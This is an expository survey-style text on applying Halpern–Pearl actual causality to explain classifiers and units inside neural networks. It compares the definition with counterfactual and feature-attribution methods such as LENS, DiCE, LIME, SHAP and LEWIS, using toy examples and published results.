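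Vaidyanathan and colleagues, including Mueller, later measured how much the two kinds of test can disagree. When they replaced one name mover's output in the ordinary prompt with its output from a prompt with different names, the margin fell by 0.294. When they put the head's ordinary output into the run on the other prompt, the margin rose by 2.575. The head looks nearly nine times as important on the second test because, in the ordinary prompt, other parts of the network compensate for the replaced output. The researchers recommend using this gap to study how units interact. They also say that only a full search over combinations is guaranteed to control for these interactions, and that such a search is intractable for the models people care about.

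### When holding a unit misleads

Holding units at their actual values can also produce causes that few people would accept. Suppose that P writes 2 to the score, Q cancels whatever P writes, and a third unit R writes 3:

P = 2, Q = −P, R = 3

score = P + Q + R = 3, with the same threshold of 2

If we remove P, Q goes to 0 and the score stays at 3. If we remove P but hold Q at −2, Q still offsets a contribution that P no longer makes, so the score falls to 1 and the label is no longer "bird". P is therefore an actual cause of "bird" under the 2015 definition, even though Q cancelled P's entire effect on the score.

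This may well happen in practice. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven families of language models, many layers partly reverse what the layer before them wrote. The layers do this in ordinary runs, with nothing removed, and the later layer adjusts its correction to the strength of what the earlier layer wrote. The average similarity was only about −0.2, where −1 would be an exact reversal, and the effect was absent from GPT-2.

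*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) raises a related objection concerning decisions by several agents. In its example, A poisons the wine and B puts the antidote in the water. B's action counts as a cause of the victim's death when the tester holds A's action fixed. The paper calls this counterintuitive and attributes it to the minimality condition, which applies to the cause but not to the variables held fixed.

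A simple precaution is to report the units held fixed along with the cause. "M, with the backup kept idle" and "P, with its correction left running" are both causes by the definition, but a reader can see that only the first identifies what produced the label.

### Who has used the definitions on hidden units?

Very few researchers seem to have applied Halpern–Pearl causes, or Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, to units inside a network. Gong and colleagues used the right kind of contingency, but as a check on self-repair rather than a test for actual causes. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), a paper on finding circuits whose parts interact, cites Halpern's book *Actual Causality*, so research on circuits and research on actual causality may be getting closer.

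Work on repairing faulty networks uses similar words for different measures:

- *Causality-based Neural Network Repair* (2022) treats hidden neurons as a structural causal model but ranks them by their *average* causal effect on an output. In the toy network, setting M to 0 changes nothing for any image, so averaging over images wouldn't help.
- *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (2023) computes a "responsibility matrix" from differences between the network's behaviour on good and bad samples, without counting changes or contingencies.
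- *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) ranks neurons by Shapley values. Repairing its top-ranked neurons worked better than repairing random ones, which is good evidence for the ranking as a repair tool but not for any claim about actual causes.

Two other papers use the Halpern–Pearl definition, but start from the failure of a physical system that contains a learned part. *Causal Repair of Learning-enabled Cyber-physical Systems* (2023) uses it for repair, and *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) applies it to failed runs of systems such as a car with a neural controller. *What caused what?* (2017) proposes an alternative, numerical account of actual causation for networks of discrete units, and suggests that it could be used to explain an image network's mistakes.

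The most similar work in circuit research is the search for minimal circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes circuits that stop working if we remove any single part from those that stop working if we remove any group of parts. The second condition is stronger because a circuit may still work without several parts even if it fails when we remove any one of them alone. For the same reason, checking ReX's explanations one pixel at a time doesn't prove them minimal.

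### Practical obstacles

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 487,344 sets of three, and for each set the tester can choose which of the other 141 heads to hold fixed. The effect of replacing a large set of heads also doesn't reliably predict the effect of replacing a smaller set within it. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads, the margin fell by 3.68, but it fell by about 4.8 when only the 26 heads of the known circuit were replaced.

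The search therefore needs guidance. Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, then rank the heads by how much their effect grows. This takes two runs per head. The ranking places a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best score computed from the intact model alone. Once the main heads are known, this ranking could help decide which other heads to hold fixed. The evidence is weaker outside this circuit, where the ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests but the average correlation was only 0.12.

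Another option is to sample. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) draw candidate causes, held variables and replacement values at random and average the results into a score, instead of checking whether *some* choice works. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause. They also warn that sampling can miss a rare held set that reveals the cause. A set of eight particular backups among 141 heads could easily be that rare.

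The effect of a single neuron may be too small to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 250,880 neurons, which form about 31 billion pairs. The median effect of removing one neuron was 0.000024, well below the 0.0001 that rounding alone could produce. Individual effects also didn't predict group effects. In all 50 groups of 100 neurons tested, the individual effects added up to an improvement in the model's predictions, but removing the whole group usually made them worse. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates neurons' effects from gradients because masking them one by one takes a lot of computation.

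Activations are also continuous. If any value is allowed, an extreme activation could probably make almost any unit a cause, much as painting in an aeroplane made the sky a cause. It is sensible to limit a unit to values it takes on real inputs, but someone has to choose those inputs.

Even within those limits, the choice of replacement value can determine whether a unit counts as a cause. In the first toy network, with B held at 0, setting M to 0 removes "bird", but setting it to 2, perhaps its average over many images, doesn't. Zero isn't a neutral value either. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 for a true statement and 3 for the matching false one. On the scale used by Ahmad and colleagues, 5 is +1, the midpoint 4 is 0, and 3 is −1. Setting the neuron to 0 puts it at −4 on that scale, so a researcher trying to delete the signal for "true" would instead push the neuron far past its value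 for the false statement.

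## What the definitions add to changing the input until the label changes

Under the 2015 version of the definition, the toy classifier's label "bird" has two actual causes, {A, C} and {B, C}. A program can find both without using any definition of causation, by hiding patches until the label changes and then restoring any patch it didn't need to hide. So what do the Halpern–Pearl conditions add for someone who only wants to explain a classifier?

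### The case for doing without them

When inputs are independent, actual causes are exactly the minimal flipping sets, so saying that a set of pixels is an actual cause of a label means only that changing those pixels changes the label and changing only some of them doesn't. ReX masks pixels, runs the network and reads off the label, as does any other search over masks. On this view, the theory adds vocabulary but no test that researchers couldn't already run.

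Beckers strengthens the argument by proving that when inputs are independent, three notions of sufficiency become equivalent, as do three notions of counterfactual dependence. His own definition of an actual cause, which differs from Halpern's, reduces to being part of a minimal sufficient explanation. Kelly and Chockler present the equivalence of causal and abductive explanations as a point in favour of the causal ones, but it also means that logicians already had the same notion. Even Chockler and Halpern doubt that there are "that many interesting examples" of problems with the simpler approach when pixels have no causal structure.

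The argument needs one qualification, because the nearest perturbation counterfactual may change more features than it has to. In Beckers's example, a bank lends if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000, so an applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 is 25,000 short. If the two features are independent, the nearest successful application by straight-line distance has about 962 more income and 4,808 more savings, a distance of 4,903. Raising savings alone takes 5,000, which is slightly further. The nearest application therefore changes both features, although changing either one alone would be enough. AC3 rules out {income, savings} as a cause for this reason, but any search that prefers to change fewer features would also reject the pair.

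### Finding more sets, and sufficient ones

A single nearest counterfactual would give either {A, C} or {B, C}, whereas the definition identifies both. This is an improvement, but other methods also provide it. DiCE, a tool from 2020, returns several counterfactuals, chosen partly for how much they differ from one another.

In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, David Watson and colleagues present LENS, a method that samples inputs from a distribution the user chooses and works through sets of features from small to large. It keeps a set if the outcome occurs in at least a proportion τ of the samples that contain the set's values, and skips any set that contains one it has already kept. The researchers prove that with exact probabilities LENS finds every minimal set and no others. With τ = 0.9 and all sixteen maskings of the toy image equally likely, it returns {C} and {A,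 B}, as Halpern's definition of explanation does. If we ask which patches to hide to get "not bird", it returns {A, C} and {B, C}.

Watson and colleagues compared LENS with DiCE on 50 people from a census dataset. DiCE might give "you are not 91 and retired" and "you are not 44 and a teacher" as separate answers, whereas LENS reports age and occupation once, with the smallest change that changes the label. LENS found smaller changes than DiCE for most people, and DiCE found no minimal candidate that LENS had missed.

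LENS has to enumerate the sets, so it can't handle raw pixels. In one experiment, Watson and colleagues reduced each email to about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line. ReX and MultEX can handle photographs, but only because they test large regions and then refine them, and that search would work just as well without calling its results causal.

Sufficiency isn't unique to the causal definitions either. Anchors, a tool from 2018, looks for conditions that keep the prediction the same with high probability while other features vary, and abductive explanations guarantee the same prediction for every input that meets the conditions. Watson and colleagues set a target probability of 0.9 for 100 loan applicants. Anchors missed it for 14% of them, while their own method, LENS, met it for all. LENS also tests necessity as well as sufficiency. For example, a network wrongly classified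 the review "read book forget movie" as positive. The words "read", "forget" and "movie" were together sufficient for that classification, and replacing any one of them with "plate" reversed it.

### Testing LIME and SHAP

Mothilal and colleagues applied both ideas to popular tools in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021). They used the Adult-Income and LendingClub datasets, with eight features each, and German-Credit, with twenty. For 200 test cases from each dataset, they took the features that LIME and SHAP ranked first, second and third.

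They then generated counterfactuals with DiCE, which three of them had developed, and with a method that Sandra Wachter and colleagues published in 2017. Wachter's method looks for an input that is close to the original but produces the desired output, and DiCE adds a reward for variety among the counterfactuals. To apply the measures of necessity and sufficiency described earlier, they asked for up to eight different counterfactuals and recorded what share of them the program found. For sufficiency, they subtracted the share found with one feature held fixed from the share found when every feature could change.

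On German-Credit, none of the top features had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%, while the features outside the top three together reached almost 100%. The top features' sufficiency was close to zero on both Adult-Income and German-Credit. LendingClub has one dominant feature, the lender's own grade for the loan, which LIME ranked first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. Changing the grade almost always produced a counterfactual, but its sufficiency was still below 20% with DiCE.

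Some of these results follow from the measures themselves. The German-Credit comparison is between one feature and seventeen, so the seventeen would probably score higher however the features were ranked. The grade has seven levels, which leaves six alternatives to the current one. When the program has to find eight different counterfactuals, the grade's necessity therefore can't exceed 75%, and a yes-or-no feature's can't exceed 12.5%.

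Sufficiency also depends on how many counterfactuals the user requests. With a perfect search, the toy image gives:

| Number requested | A (wing) held | C (head) held | D (sky) held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/8 |

The wing and the irrelevant sky get the same score when the user requests one counterfactual. The sky's score rises as the user requests more, because holding any patch fixed leaves fewer altered images to find.

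Mothilal and colleagues also ranked features by how often they changed across the counterfactuals. On German-Credit, the correlation between DiCE's ranking and those of LIME and SHAP was below 0.25 and sometimes negative. DiCE ranked the same two features highest in 98% of cases, while LIME ranked them 13th and 18th.

The disagreements were larger for a network that predicts hospital admissions from 222 features, where the scores from LIME and SHAP were almost uncorrelated. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced nearly twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second, because for about 26% of patients the third was the nurse's rating of the case's severity. Someone who used only LIME might also have concluded that demographic features hardly mattered, but the other two methods contradicted this.

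Later work makes the gap between the two kinds of ranking look less fundamental. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) uses counterfactuals as the comparison inputs for Shapley values, so that the scores point more directly to useful changes. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions on the counterfactuals, Shapley-based scores are equivalent to counts of how often features change. So at least part of the disagreement in 2021 probably arose because the two methods compared each case with different inputs. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* treats sufficiency and necessity as one problem and relates it to Shapley values.

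The finding that top-ranked features are often not sufficient has held up better. On credit applications and spam emails, Watson and colleagues found that LENS's sets were more sufficient than SHAP's top features at every size they tried. LENS was bound to do well because it chose its sets by the same measure, but the result still shows that more sufficient sets existed.

These experiments used little of the causal definition, which is what matters for the deflationary argument. Mothilal and colleagues considered only but-for causes and treated features as independent. They drew on actual causality to decide what to measure, but an ordinary counterfactual generator could make all the measurements.

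### Scores and the choice of inputs

The degree of responsibility and the Shapley value both give overdetermined features a score above zero, but only responsibility measures how many other features must change before a given feature becomes decisive. For independent inputs, anyone with the minimal flipping sets can compute responsibility from their sizes without further causal theory, but the sets alone don't provide a reason to score features this way.

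Probabilistic scores are closer rivals. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, define three of them for a system called LEWIS:

- **Necessity:** among cases with the feature and the good outcome, how often would removing the feature have removed the outcome?
- **Sufficiency:** among cases with neither, how often would adding the feature have produced the outcome?
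- **Necessity and sufficiency:** among all cases, how often would the outcome occur with the feature and not without it?

In one of their loan examples, an applicant who was refused a loan would have had a 28% chance of approval if the loan had been for furniture. Another applicant, who was approved, would have had a 53% chance of refusal with a worse credit history.

For the toy image, with all sixteen maskings equally likely, the scores are:

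| Patch | Necessity | Sufficiency | Both | Halpern's best α | Necessity, full photograph only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wing) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0 |
| B (foot) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0 |
| C (head) | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 0 |
| D (sky) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LEWIS's scores rank the patches sensibly when averaged over many images. For the full photograph alone, the necessity score fails as the but-for test does, so the user has to score sets of patches instead. Halpern's α is higher for the wing because it also counts images where the wing matters only together with the head.

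Watson and colleagues instead define necessity as the share of cases with the outcome that also have the feature. The sky then scores 1/2 because it is visible in five of the ten "bird" images. Halpern's α is better at excluding irrelevant features, although LENS avoids the problem in this example by first selecting sets for sufficiency.

The explicit set of contexts, K, is useful, but other methods now offer something similar. LENS requires the user to state a distribution over inputs, and Watson and colleagues show that SHAP, Anchors and counterfactual search all fit their framework with different choices of distribution. LEWIS can compute its scores for one person, for everyone, or for a group such as all male applicants. A user who wants to explain "no tumour" relative to suspicious scans could therefore specify those scans without using Halpern's definition.

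### When the variables affect one another

The deflationary argument depends on independence, and Beckers's account shows what changes without it. He distinguishes three kinds of sufficiency:

- **Weak:** setting some variables guarantees the outcome if nobody interferes with the others.
- **Direct:** setting them guarantees the outcome whatever anyone does to the others.
- **Strong:** setting them guarantees the outcome as long as nobody interferes with certain named variables.

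In the loan example, savings also depend on income and an initial deposit. Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient for the loan. An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 are only weakly sufficient. They lead to savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000, but if the applicant then spends 20,000 of the savings, the total falls to 150,000 and the bank refuses the loan. Beckers therefore prefers strong sufficiency, from which the applicant would learn not to spend the savings.

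Three kinds of counterfactual differ in how they treat the variables that aren't being changed. A perturbation counterfactual holds them all fixed, while an ordinary causal counterfactual lets them respond. Halpern's 2015 version lets the tester choose which of them to hold fixed, so it includes the other two as extreme cases.

Under Beckers's own definition, an actual cause is part of a good sufficient explanation, and at least one other value couldn't take its place there. Suppose an applicant has an income of 250,000 and savings of 125,000. The savings are high enough that the bank would lend whatever the income. An income of 250,000 is also enough by itself, but one of 200,000 isn't. Beckers therefore counts having the higher income rather than the lower one as a cause. This is useful to an applicant who plans to spend the savings and is considering a job that pays less. Under Halpern's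 2015 version, the income is only part of a cause.

The extra condition also prevents bad advice. If a fire sets off sprinklers that put it out, the fire and working sprinklers together guarantee that the building survives. But having no fire would guarantee this whether or not the sprinklers worked, so the fire isn't a cause of the building's survival.

Galhotra and colleagues also offer a competing method here. It uses a diagram of which features affect which, and can estimate its scores from past data without the exact equations. It can also detect indirect influence. In one case they cite, an online shop set prices by customers' distance from competitors' stores, which disadvantaged people with low incomes although the algorithm never used income.

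Watson and colleagues likewise let changes spread through a causal model of credit applicants. For one 23-year-old, the suggestion with the lowest cost score was then turning 24, at 0.07, compared with at least 1 when they treated features as independent. However, they set the required probability of success to zero in this example, so the low score doesn't mean that the change would reliably work.

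Watson and colleagues disagree with Galhotra's group, who they say regard non-causal uses of necessity and sufficiency as misleading. Beckers's distinction between explaining a model and guiding action resolves much of this dispute, because only guiding action requires knowing how the inputs affect one another.

The rival methods still have no equivalent of holding *selected* variables at their actual values. In the example of the two coupled pixels, the first pixel switches the second off and the label is "active" if either is lit. If all four settings of the power supplies are equally likely, both supplies have a LEWIS necessity of 1/2, a sufficiency of 1 and a combined score of 1/2. When both supplies are on, each has a necessity of 0. The two supplies have identical scores, although only the first is a cause under the 2015 version.

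Beckers gives an example where this matters more. Billy rejects every religious job applicant, Cindy rejects every non-religious one, and a company hires only people whom neither rejects. Making a religious applicant non-religious doesn't change the outcome, because Cindy then rejects them instead of Billy. A fairness test based on ordinary counterfactuals therefore detects no unfairness, and all of LEWIS's scores are zero. But if we hold fixed the fact that Cindy didn't reject this applicant and change the applicant's religion, the company hires them. Religion is therefore an actual cause of the rejection under both the 2015 version and Beckers's definition.

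Galhotra and colleagues write that their combined score is non-zero exactly when a feature causally influences the decision. The hiring example contradicts this if influence includes determining who rejects the applicant. A score of zero is still correct in one sense for the applicant, since changing religion wouldn't have got them the job.

### Which tasks need the full definition?

| Task | What is enough |
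|---|---|
| Find a change that alters a classifier's label | a perturbation counterfactual |
| Find a small part of a photograph that keeps the label | a search over masks, such as ReX |
| List all the minimal sets for a few features | LENS or a logic-based tool |
| Tell people how to get a different decision | a causal model of their situation, with a warning about what to leave alone |
| Explain "no tumour" relative to certain scans | a sufficiency test on those scans |
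| Find out which of several interacting parts produced an outcome | the full definition, or a rival definition of actual causation |

The last task includes auditing a chain of models for discrimination and finding the unit inside a network that produced a label while its backup was idle. In the hiring example, an auditor who can rerun the chain needs only one extra test, which is to change the applicant's religion while holding Cindy's decision fixed. If the chain has more parts, the auditor has to choose which ones to hold fixed, and each added part doubles the number of choices. An auditor who can see only the final decision can't run this test, and so can't use the definition to identify who was responsible for the rejection.
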